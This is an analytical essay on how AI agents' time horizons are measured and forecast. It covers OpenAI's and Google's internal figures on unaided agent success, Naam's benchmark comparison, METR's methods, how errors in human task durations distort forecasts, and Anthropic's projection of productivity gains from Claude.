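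A second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, followed on November 18. It estimated how often agents finished a task with no human intervention at all, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the results for two bands:

| Estimated human time | Completed unaided, March 2026 | Completed unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
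| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The remaining tasks may not all have failed, since an agent may have finished some of them after a correction. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, overlooks this by saying that agents fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). The 75% is based on a 25% rate of success without intervention.

### Better agents or different tasks

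OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Such a change could have a large effect on the overall success rate, because success varies widely by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, compared with 25% for writing inference and serving code. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of work and monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the total, overall success would rise from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI's September report lists monitoring among the uses that had grown notably since January.

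The duration of a monitoring task can also be hard to define. A person who watches a training run for five hours spends most of that time waiting, so the task could count as five hours or twenty minutes, depending on whether the estimate includes the wait. The September report doesn't specify whether its estimates include it.

Less supervision could raise the figures too. By October, over two thirds of researchers typically had four or more agents running at once at the busiest point of their day. Someone watching a single agent may step in at the first sign of trouble, while someone running four may not notice until the agent has fixed the problem itself. Only the second task counts as unaided, even if the agents were equally capable.

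Still, success doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other within seven months, and better models probably explain a fair part of the increase. As agents improved, researchers may also have given them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

### Time horizons implied by OpenAI's figures

The two bands allow a rough calculation of time horizons using METR's logistic formula. If the typical task lies at the geometric middle of its band (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the curves give:

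| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2.2 h | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, compared with the 3.6 months METR reported in November for its own tasks. The 80% horizon hardly changed, but it is much less certain. Success was below 50% in both bands, so the 80% point is an extrapolation to far shorter tasks. If October's success rate in the longer band had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, and at 38% it would have been about 7 minutes. The 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 hours in both cases.

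In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Extending the October curve to tasks of three working days gives an unaided success rate of about 17%. That rate is compatible with the announcement, because OpenAI's definition of an intern requires only that the system can do such tasks under human direction.

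### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares models' time horizons at 80% success on internal work and on benchmarks. For matching models, the benchmark horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimates that the best models available on September 1 had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

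OpenAI's 12 minutes is close to the 16 calculated above, so Naam's reading of OpenAI's data seems reasonable. Google's 9 minutes is harder to assess because we can't tell from a ratio which tasks Google sampled, who estimated their length or what counted as success. The similarity to OpenAI's figure could therefore be a coincidence.

Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favoring clearly defined tasks that a program can score, whereas real work is far messier. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

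### A reconstructed benchmark

For the benchmark side of this comparison, Naam estimates METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An error in converting scores to horizons would cause errors in the ratios.

METR's November update found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, but at 50% success, while Naam's 26.7 hours is meant to be an 80% horizon. METR's 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, and about ten times shorter for Claude Opus 4.6. A 50% horizon of 27 hours would therefore correspond to an 80% horizon of roughly 3 to 7 hours, which is 13 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. So a gap of about 33-fold is at the high end of what METR's measurements support, and a 133-fold gap appears to be a product of the conversion.

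Naam's post responds to three objections: that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some real tasks are impossible. Such a lead could help explain the larger ratios, which compare OpenAI's and Google's internal work with the best models from any company. It can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because Naam matched those by model.

### Whose twelve minutes

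The benchmark times and OpenAI's estimates may also assume different levels of familiarity with the code. Kwa and colleagues timed people who had relevant expertise but were new to the project, while OpenAI's estimates may assume one of its own researchers, who knows the code. In METR's repository, newcomers needed roughly 80 minutes more than maintainers on each of four small issues. If the same were true at OpenAI, a job that takes an insider 12 minutes would take a newcomer about an hour and a half. The gap between that and Naam's matched benchmark horizon of about 6.6 hours (33 × 12 minutes) would be about fourfold instead of 33-fold.

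The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of four issues and a guess about the assumptions behind the estimates. The error could also go the other way. Language models overestimated how long people take on the Cybench security puzzles, and if OpenAI's estimator does the same, the true internal horizon is shorter than 12 minutes and the gap is wider.

Ordinary differences between people matter less. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between individuals would move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

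Even an accurate ratio of 33 would probably exaggerate the difference in ability. The internal horizons are 9 and 12 minutes, and Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks in this range barely get harder for AI as they get longer. If internal work follows the same pattern, a small gain in reliability could make the 80% horizon several times longer.

### Impossible tasks and the 80% threshold

A benchmark builder removes broken tasks. Real work includes requests that lack a vital detail, experiments that can't work and jobs that the user drops halfway through. Such tasks reduce the success rate at every length, and they affect the 80% horizon far more than the 50% one. Suppose an agent's horizons are 4 hours and 1 hour on tasks that can be completed unaided (β = 1), and some share of all requests can't be:

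| Share that can't succeed unaided | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 h | 60 min |
| 10% | 3.2 h | 30 min |
| 15% | 2.8 h | 15 min |
| 20% | 2.4 h | none |

When such tasks make up 15% of the total, the agent's 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its former length. At 20%, the agent can't succeed 80% of the time on tasks of any length. The figures in the table could also explain slow growth. If people become more ambitious and the share rises from 10% to 15%, the 80% horizon halves, which would cancel out a doubling in what the agent can do.

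OpenAI's rule about interventions could have a similar effect. METR's tests also allow no human help, but METR writes complete instructions beforehand. If a researcher forgets to tell the agent which dataset to use and adds it ten minutes later, that may count as an intervention under OpenAI's rule, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

Messiness alone might also produce much of the gap. Among METR's longer tasks, each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, three more points would reduce an 80% success rate to 56%. An agent would need to succeed on 104% of the cleaner tasks to succeed on 80% of the messier ones, so no task length would qualify. The relationship can't stay linear at that extreme, but messier work could easily cut an 80% horizon by a large factor.

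Agents may struggle more with such work because of how they are trained. According to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and math, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. OpenAI's interviewees complained about agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

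Naam's conclusion depends on what causes the gap. If the cause is messy work, Naam is right that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do alone at a company. If the gap comes mostly from comparing insiders' times with newcomers' times, agents could be almost as capable at work as on benchmarks. If the cause is impossible tasks, Naam is partly right, because such tasks limit how much work a company can hand over but show little about the agent's skill. The published figures don't separate these causes. OpenAI could begin to separate them by having contractors redo a few dozen of its internal tasks under METR's timing rules.

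Naam's claim about growth is less well supported than the claim about the gap. OpenAI's data suggest that the 80% horizon grew slowly, but that figure is the most sensitive to small errors and to changes in what people delegate. The 50% horizon on internal work grew more slowly than METR's trend, but still fast.

### Human steering at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the company's model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some components of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

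Estimating a duration from the finished code couldn't have revealed this, because the estimate doesn't depend on how much an engineer steered the agent. The 88% figure also shows why the share of code written by AI is a poor measure of autonomy, because an agent can write nearly all of a change while a person makes the decisions that determine whether it works.

But a steering rate ignores the size of the work. Suppose the 12% of changes that needed no human steering take 10 minutes each and the other 88% take two hours. The unsteered changes would make up only about 1% of the estimated hours. If the durations were reversed, the unsteered changes would make up most of the hours. A one-line hint also counts the same as an afternoon of joint debugging.

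OpenAI's November figures give the rate of unaided success by estimated task duration. They aren't comparable with Google's 12%, because OpenAI counts only tasks that people chose to delegate, while Google's figure covers code changes generally. An engineer who writes everything by hand lowers the share of unsteered changes at Google but doesn't affect OpenAI's success rate.

Anthropic uses a third definition, under which Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The same task could therefore count as led by Claude at Anthropic and as steered by a human at Google. According to The Rundown AI, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic weights each task by how long people work on it, and Claude itself supplied some of the ratings.

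## How errors in task time pass into forecasts of autonomy

A forecast based on time horizons needs three numbers: the current horizon, its doubling time and the target task length. Suppose the horizon is 27 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, as Kinniment and colleagues found for the best public models, and the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The target is 2.63 doublings away, so agents would reach it in 9.5 months, around September 2027. Even if the trend holds, that date applies only to tasks with checkable answers and to a 50% success rate. It also depends on the human task durations used to estimate the horizon and doubling time, and some errors in those durations shift the date much more than others.

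### Constant errors, compression and drift

If every task duration is wrong by the same factor k, the forecast date for reaching a target horizon is off by log2(k) doubling times. Durations that are ten times too long make the horizon look ten times too long, so agents reach the target 3.3 doublings later than forecast. This delay is 23 months at a seven-month doubling time but 12 months at 3.6, so a constant error shifts the date less when growth is faster. If the 33-fold gap that Naam found between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI were constant, it would delay the date by 18 months at the faster rate. The gap may not be constant, since OpenAI's internal 50% horizon seems to double only about every five months.

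Compression changes the measured growth rate. With the slope b used earlier, a true doubling time of D appears as D/b, so if b = 0.5, a doubling time of 3.6 months appears to be 7.2 months.

The error in the forecast date grows with the distance to the target. If the estimates are right for 27-hour tasks, the forecaster expects month-long tasks in 19 months instead of 9.5. If they are instead right for one-hour tasks, the 27-hour horizon is estimated at 5.2 hours, and the forecast lengthens to three years. Labels that exaggerate differences in length, like those for SWE-bench Verified, have b above 1 and make forecasts too early.

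Estimator drift adds to the apparent growth rate in doublings per year. Suppose an estimator's ratings of equally long tasks rise by 50% a year, which is 0.58 doublings. A true doubling time of 12 months then looks like 7.6 months, and one of 3.6 months looks like 3.1. If the tasks weren't getting longer, the estimates would still double about every 20 months.

Drift is mainly a risk for records of real use, such as Codex requests, because researchers rate new tasks every month. A benchmark's durations stay the same for every AI tested on it. But if its builders later add longer tasks and rate them with an estimator that gives longer times, the error increases with task length and has the same effect as b above 1.

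Changing the estimator once can also look like growth, especially in a short series. If a new model gives 50% longer estimates, the change adds 1.4 doublings a year to the apparent growth rate between the first and last points of a five-month series. In a five-year series, it adds only about 0.1 doublings a year.

### Why random errors don't cancel out

Random errors in estimated task times tend to cancel out for a typical task, but not at the ends of the range. Most task suites have more 15-hour tasks than 60-hour ones, so the tasks rated at 30 hours include more 15-hour tasks rated too high than 60-hour tasks rated too low. An agent that passes these shorter tasks appears able to complete 30-hour tasks.

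To work out the size of the effect, measure every duration in doublings, as a base-2 logarithm. Suppose true task lengths x follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation τ. Each estimate w equals x plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. The agent's chance of success follows a probit curve, which has nearly the same shape as METR's logistic curve:

p = Φ((H − x)/s)

Here H is the true 50% horizon, s sets how gradually success declines and Φ is the cumulative bell curve. Among tasks with the same estimate w, the average true length is:

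m + λ(w − m), where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Since λ is below 1, the true lengths are closer to the mean than the estimates are. Success crosses 50% where this average equals H, so the apparent horizon W satisfies:

W − m = (H − m)/λ

With τ = 2 and σ = 1, λ is 0.8. A horizon 3 doublings above the average task appears to be 3.75 doublings above it, or about 1.7 times too long, and a horizon 3 doublings below the average appears about 1.7 times too short. As agents improve from one end of this range to the other, their horizons seem to grow 25% faster than they do, so a true doubling time of 4.5 months looks like 3.6 months.

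The distortion depends on how large the errors are compared with the real differences between tasks. A March 2026 note by Alexander Barry of METR puts the standard deviation at about 1.1 doublings for one timed attempt and 1.5 for one expert estimate. Averaging four successful attempts halves the first figure. The table shows how much too fast growth would look:

| Typical difference from the average task length | Four timed successes per task | One expert estimate per task |
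|---|---|---|
| Factor of 10 | 3% | 21% |
| Factor of 4 | 8% | 57% |
| Factor of 2 | 32% | 230% |

METR's suite is closest to the first row because its tasks range from seconds to 30 hours. A benchmark with only long tasks would be further down.

### Estimators that hedge

Some estimators make random errors that do not shift the 50% horizon. Suppose an estimator moves its guess towards a typical length whenever a task description is vague, just far enough that the tasks it rates at eight hours take eight hours on average, and likewise for its other estimates. The true lengths then scatter evenly around each estimate on a logarithmic scale, and the 50% horizon stays correct.

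The curve of success rate against estimated task time still flattens, because tasks with the same estimate actually vary in length. If the true 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, errors as large as those in METR's expert estimates would make it appear to be less than a fifth. For example, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon would appear to be 2.3 hours instead of 3.

All these cases can be described by one slope, g, of the straight line fitted to predict the logarithm of the true duration from the logarithm of the estimate. On a fixed set of tasks, horizon growth looks 1/g times as fast as it really is. The slope is λ for independent random errors, 1 for the hedging estimator, and 1/b for compression without random error. The exponent of 0.9 that Jones found for software projects is a slope of this kind, and it would make growth look 11% too fast.

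The estimated average length of users' requests depends on b instead. If an estimator's estimates vary as widely as the true durations and have a log correlation of 0.5 with them, slightly higher than Claude's on software tickets, then b and g are both 0.5. Using this estimator on users' requests would make their length appear to grow at half its true rate. Using it to supply the durations for a benchmark would make agents' horizons appear to grow at twice their true rate. A company could therefore understate one trend and exaggerate the other with the same model and prompt.

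The next table applies the errors to the original example, where agents really reach month-long tasks in 9.5 months:

| Error in the human durations | Apparent horizon | Apparent doubling time | Forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 h | 3.6 months | 9.5 months |
| All twice too long | 54 h | 3.6 months | 5.9 months |
| Compression (b = 0.5), right at 27 hours | 27 h | 7.2 months | 19 months |
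| Compression (b = 0.5), right at one hour | 5.2 h | 7.2 months | 36 months |
| Drift of 50% a year | 27 h | 3.1 months | 8.1 months |
| Random error (τ = 2, σ = 1), horizon 3 doublings above average | 45 h | 2.9 months | 5.4 months |

### METR's attempt to remove the noise

The derivation assumes bell curves, so it is useful to compare it with results from real data. Barry used SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adding extra random errors to METR's task lengths, refitting the horizons 200 times at each level of noise, and measuring how the horizons changed. Extrapolating that relationship back to zero noise gives an estimate of the true horizon.

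The 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the best model on METR's suite, fell by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed. Both results fit the derivation, which predicts the largest overestimates for models whose horizons are far longer than the average task. If the average task in the suite takes 15 minutes, this drop means that Opus 4.6's distance from the average was inflated by 13%. That is between the 3% and 21% in the first row of the table above, as expected for a mixture of timed and estimated tasks.

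Barry warns against relying on the exact figure. When the simulation added about as much noise as the data probably already contain, Opus 4.6's time horizon rose by anywhere from zero to 150%. Barry therefore can't rule out any true correction from no change to a 60% reduction. Capping every task at eight hours, a cruder way to limit overestimates, lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

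A 36% cut in a model's time horizon is 0.65 doublings, which delays a forecast by just over two months at the current rate. The cut matters more for claims that progress has recently accelerated. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, horizons double 1.67 times in half a year. If 0.65 of those doublings come from noise in the newest model's result, the true doubling time is 5.9 months. Over three years, the same correction raises the doubling time from 3.6 months to only about 3.9.

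Barry also tried curves other than the logistic one. Reasonable alternatives lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version that gave every AI the same slope predicted held-out results best. With that version, removing the noise lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by only 6%, so much of the sensitivity to noise seems to come from fitting a separate slope to each AI.

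In Barry's view, the choice of tasks matters more than any of this and often changes a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell, which raised the growth expected over a year from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

The uncertainty about a single model can be even larger. Cotra cites an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and at 3.6 months per doubling, the two ends are 13 months apart.

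### Carrying human uncertainty through to the trend

METR's usual analysis treats each task's human duration as known exactly. In fact, the durations are uncertain because of small numbers of attempts, failed attempts and tasks that no contractor completed. In a November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through to the horizons and doubling times, and the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.

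The reanalysis's other results are easier to compare as shifts in the forecast date. The 2.3-fold systematic error shifts a forecast by a little over four months at the current rate, and counting failed attempts brings it forward by one to two months. The changes in doubling time, all under 10%, would move the 9.5-month forecast by less than a month.

The derivation predicts this stability when the timed tasks vary widely in length. Giving every AI the same tasks also helps, because an unusually slow contractor affects all the AIs with time horizons near that task's length, and the error partly cancels when we compare them. The exception noted earlier, that METR may have timed more skilled people on harder tasks, remains untested.

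### When equal jumps in time aren't equally hard

Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption, that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AIs. The curve is close to straight except for the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

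Nguyen and Fithian's models scored better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures of predictive performance on unseen tasks. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. An AI with a 15-minute horizon was only slightly more likely to succeed than one with a 4-minute horizon, whatever the task's length. Some of the new horizon estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals, but Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

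Forecasts depend on how difficulty rises with human time beyond 30 hours, which nobody knows. If AI ability keeps rising at its current pace and each doubling of human time beyond 27 hours adds as much difficulty as before, the wait for month-long tasks would be 9.5 months. It would be 19 months if each doubling added twice as much difficulty, and under five months if each added half as much. Random errors in the durations can't cause this uncertainty, and resolving it would require longer tasks with reliable durations.

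### Why model estimates don't inherit this robustness

METR's doubling time survives all these checks, but this is little evidence that a trend based on model estimates would too. The checks mostly vary the sizes of errors that differ from person to person and from task to task. When one model supplies every duration, its errors are likely to depend on what the tasks involve. It might consistently overestimate the time for clever puzzles and underestimate it for tedious file edits. If benchmark builders rely more on tedious work to make tasks long, these errors compress the range of estimated durations, and rating more tasks doesn't reduce that compression.

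METR's trend also benefits from several years of data and tasks that take from seconds to 30 hours. OpenAI's Codex figures cover five months, and most requests probably fall in a much narrower range of durations. A short period and a narrow range both make drift and random errors more damaging. The November suite falls in between, because its durations are mostly estimates but the trend as a whole also rests on years of results from tasks that people were timed on.

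Agreement with other benchmarks is weak reassurance if they share the same faults. In a comment on Transformer, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's comparison across different fields doesn't show its trend is robust, because annotators guessed many of the durations and AI companies train heavily for all the benchmarks. His objection casts more doubt on the durations than on the direction of the trend, since no plausible labeling error would make GPT-4 look better than Claude Opus 4.6.

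AI estimates may nevertheless become standard. A commenter on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* lists calibrated AI judges of difficulty, which could replace human timings, as an active area of research. Calibration would help if it brought g close to 1. To measure g, researchers need both estimates and timings for a random sample of the benchmark's tasks. Random noise in the timings makes this slope less precise but doesn't bias it, so one attempt per task would be enough with a large sample.

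The calibration would hold only for similar tasks, because a hedging estimator's guesses lag behind actual durations when typical tasks get longer. Researchers would have to keep recalibrating, which would again require people to spend days on each task.

### From even odds to reliable work

Many decisions about autonomy depend on high success rates, for which the evidence is weaker. At a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon and reaches any given length two doublings later, or 7.2 months at the current rate. Random errors in task time distort that gap. In the example with τ = 2 and σ = 1, the 50% horizon came out at 1.7 times its true length, but the 80% horizon would be only about 6% too long, so it would appear to be less than a sixth of the 50% horizon instead of a quarter.

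Moss argues in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons, which METR describes as something of an afterthought, are about ten times too long. Moss's reason is that a random task of a given length may be much harder than average. This correction would delay forecasts of reliable work by a year at the current rate, but it looks too large to me. METR's curve pools attempts on all tasks of similar length, so it already counts the unusually hard ones, and most of Barry's alternative curves raise the 80% horizon. Moss also treats human times as exact, so errors in those times show up as extra variation in difficulty.

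A flatter curve makes the horizon less certain. At a β of 1, a success rate that is 5 percentage points too high makes the 50% horizon about 1.2 times too long. If the curve is a quarter as steep, the same error makes the horizon 2.2 times too long. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) found a curve about that flat when workers evaluated AI on tasks from the labor market. To see whether inaccurate durations could explain it, the researchers started with a slope as steep as METR's and added random error. They needed a median error of 5.5-fold to reproduce the flat curve, and they consider an error that large implausible. The median error in METR's expert estimates is about twofold. The flat curve is probably a real feature of those tasks, and any time horizon computed from them would be very sensitive to how strictly people judge success.

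Some researchers also use the shape of the curve to predict how agents behave during long jobs. If the risk of failure per hour falls as a job goes on, an agent that gets through the first day is less likely to fail on the second. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's type of curve can't show that the risk falls. METR's curves typically have a β of 1 or less, and such curves fit a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, provided that the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Errors in the durations make the problem worse by flattening the curve, which makes the risk appear to fall.

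Repeated attempts at the same task show how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the task. Nguyen and Fithian found that an AI's attempts at a task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, against about 60% if attempts were independent. In Zhao's four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which the longer and shorter versions of the job shared. A forecaster who treats a long job as a string of short ones may therefore be too optimistic.

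### Equal units and the meaning of a doubling

All of these calculations treat every doubling of the horizon as an equal gain. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI capability has equal units. One more degree on a thermometer is always the same amount of extra heat, whereas a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not that the improvement is twice as large as the previous one.

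Lewis illustrates this with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, whose 50% horizons were 293 and 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one upgrade would be a larger advance than all progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Measuring capability by the logarithm of the horizon avoids that conclusion, but that scale is also a choice. On METR's suite, each doubling of the horizon corresponds to passing about 14 more of the 228 tasks (6%), so a steady rise in the number of tasks passed looks like exponential growth when the horizon is measured in hours.

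Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in the time horizon reflects people as much as AI, because the time people need rises exponentially as tasks get harder for them. The horizon could therefore grow exponentially while capability, in some more natural sense, rose linearly.

Forecasting when agents will be able to do month-long tasks requires a reason to expect the past pattern of growth in time horizons to continue, even if it doesn't strictly require each doubling to represent the same gain in ability. That pattern depends partly on which tasks METR collected. Lewis points out that horizons began growing faster in 2024, around the time models moved from METR's single-step tasks to its longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress would look like a sudden acceleration.

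Lewis admits that the evidence is far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would look the same. Starting from 27 hours, the forecast for month-long tasks is 9.5 months away at a doubling time of 3.6 months, but 18 months away at the seven-month doubling time METR first reported. Even if Lewis is right about 2024, the faster rate may be the better guide to longer tasks, because they resemble METR's multi-step tasks more than they resemble picking out a file.

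The definition of the horizon can change the growth rate even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon relative to human reliability and finds a doubling time of 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. In a year, the horizon would grow about 80 times longer at the first rate and 3.4 times longer at the second.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of growth curve. Moss fitted four growth models to METR's results, and all four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. More accurate human task durations would reduce uncertainty about what agents can do now, but they would not show which curve future progress will follow.

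## From estimated hours to labor substitution

Predicting employment from even a correct forecast of what agents can do also requires knowing how long a task takes without AI, how much of that time AI saves, what share of an occupation's working time the task fills, how many workers use AI for it, and what happens to the time saved.

If AI saves 84% of the time on 90-minute tasks that fill a tenth of the working week, and half the people in the occupation use AI for them, the average saving is 0.84 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 4.2% of working time. In an occupation of 1,000 full-time workers, that equals the hours of 42 workers. Task length affects this result only through the percentage of time saved, so a rise in the length of the tasks people give to AI doesn't by itself mean that AI replaces more labor. Estimates of task time also don't show whether any of the 42 jobs would disappear.

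### Anthropic's projection

In its study of Claude.ai conversations, Anthropic carried its time estimates through the first four steps. It calculated that the models of late 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for a decade. This would double the average growth rate since 2019, which is 1.8% a year.

The calculation gives each occupational task a gain equal to the natural logarithm of the time without AI divided by the time with it. The median conversation had an estimated saving of 84%, which leaves 16% of the original time. That is a 6.25-fold speedup and a log gain of 1.83. Tasks that didn't appear in the sample get a gain of zero. Anthropic then weights the gains by time and wages and spreads the total over ten years:

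annual gain ≈ (1/10) × Σ (occupation's share of US wages) × (task's share of the occupation's time) × ln(time without AI / time with AI)

An extra 1.8% growth a year for ten years would make output per hour about 20% higher. With a typical log gain near 1.8, AI would need to speed up only about a tenth of all working time, weighted by wages, for this to happen. Software developers contribute 19% of the total gain, and general and operations managers about 6%. Restaurants, construction and retail contribute little because few of their tasks appear in the conversations.

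Anthropic assumes every US employer adopts AI within ten years, and says the result isn't a prediction. If adoption stopped at half of the relevant work, the gain would be about half as large. Better models would increase the gain.

### The inputs Claude supplied

Claude estimated three of the inputs: how long each task takes without AI, how long it takes with AI, and what share of an occupation's time it fills. To estimate the time shares, Claude was given an occupation's name and a list of its tasks, and estimated how many hours a week a typical worker spends on each. For example, it estimated that programmers spend 23% of their time writing and maintaining code. Only the wage and employment figures came from government statistics.

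Anthropic's two checks, one using different prompts and the other using software tickets, tested only the estimates of how long tasks take without AI. An error in the share of time workers spend on a task causes a proportional error in that task's contribution to the result. If programmers actually spend 35% of their time on code, the contribution from that task should be about 50% larger.

Errors in task time behave differently because the formula uses the logarithm of a ratio. If Claude's estimates of aided and unaided time are both twice the true values, the estimated saving doesn't change. Random errors that are equally likely to double or halve an estimate tend to cancel out across many tasks. A consistent error in only one of the times does not cancel, and on software tickets Claude's estimates of unaided time were too long overall.

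The table applies two such errors to a 90-minute task. The last column shows the result if every task in the projection changes in the same proportion.

| Assumption | Time saved | Speedup | Log gain | Added growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's estimates are right | 84% | 6.25 | 1.83 | 1.8 points |
| Unaided time is really 45 minutes | 68% | 3.1 | 1.14 | 1.1 points |
| User spends 15 more minutes checking | 67% | 3.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 points |
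| Both | 35% | 1.5 | 0.43 | 0.4 points |

Correcting a twofold overestimate of unaided time lowers the log gain by 38%. The correction subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the task, so the proportional reduction is larger where the estimated saving is small. An estimated saving of 50% would fall to zero. Claude estimated a 20% saving for checking diagnostic images, and after the same correction that task would take 60% longer with AI than without it.

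Claude may underestimate the time users spend checking its work. The prompt told Claude to include time spent reviewing the output and running code elsewhere, but Claude can't observe what a user does after closing the chat. Experiments that randomly assigned people to work with or without AI have typically found smaller savings. Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which AI made people slower, although many of these trials used older models. If 40% were typical, the formula would give about 0.5 points a year.

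Users favor tasks that suit Claude, and the projection applies the time saved on those tasks to all paid work of the same kind. Some of the tasks are coursework or hobbies, and others, like the optional dashboards at Anthropic, are things nobody would have paid a person to do. Even a large time saving on these tasks doesn't free up any paid working time.

The projection could also be too low, because it leaves out the cost of hiring and briefing a professional, any gains from reorganizing a company around AI, and any effect of AI on the pace of invention.

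### Counting failures and slow tasks

The original projection treated every conversation as a success for Claude. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report measured success rates and revised the projection. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, adjusting for failures lowers the projected gain to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points a year. Adjusting for tasks that AI can't speed up and that hold back the rest of a job lowers it further, to between 0.6 and 0.8.

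Multiplying 1.8 by Claude's average success rate in chat, 67%, gives the upper figure of 1.2. If the revision works this way, 1.2 is probably still too high. If 100 reports would each take an hour by hand, trying all of them with AI takes 16 hours, and redoing the 33 failures by hand takes another 33, for a total of 49. Output per hour therefore roughly doubles, whereas multiplying the log gain by 67% implies that it more than triples. With a twofold speedup on every task, the projection would be 0.7 points a year before counting any slow tasks. But a failed draft can still save some time, so the right figure may be between 0.7 and 1.2.

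Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, so the revision corrects one set of model judgments with another.

Slow tasks matter because the original formula assumes that workers can make good use of the extra output from tasks AI speeds up. If programmers keep spending 23% of their time on code and work 6.25 times as fast, they write 6.25 times as much of it. By the formula, their total output rises by 52%. But if each piece of code needs the same testing, meetings and documentation as before, and AI speeds up none of that, a week's work takes 0.77 + 0.23/6.25, or 81%, of the original time, and output rises by only 24%. Even if AI wrote code instantly, output could rise by no more than 30%.

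Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who uses AI to write reports but still has to travel to each house. As the writing gets faster, travel and inspection take up a larger share of the job, and further improvements in AI matter less. Many jobs will fall between the two extremes, because people can change how much of each task they do.

### Asking workers to rate AI's answers

Projections from chat transcripts rely on a model to estimate both the time a task takes and its outcome. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, a study from MIT FutureTech, uses workers' judgments for both instead. Its July 2026 version covers 6,648 occupational tasks, 41 models and more than 60,000 ratings.

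AI still shaped the tasks, since GPT-4 selected those for which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, and GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. The models answered in up to 700 words. The study then recruited US workers through Prolific, an online survey platform, and required at least six months' experience in the occupation.

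Each worker confirmed that an example was realistic and rated five answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The worker also estimated how long the task would take, almost always after reading the answers. The durations are therefore expert estimates, and a polished answer may have influenced them.

The preliminary version, from spring 2026, reported that the best models had a 50% success rate on tasks of three to four hours in mid-2024 and on one-week tasks by the third quarter of 2025. In the same data, success on the three- to four-hour tasks rose only from about 50% to 65%, a less dramatic change than the growth in task length suggests. The July version instead emphasizes a rise from 60% to 70% on tasks of an hour and a half.

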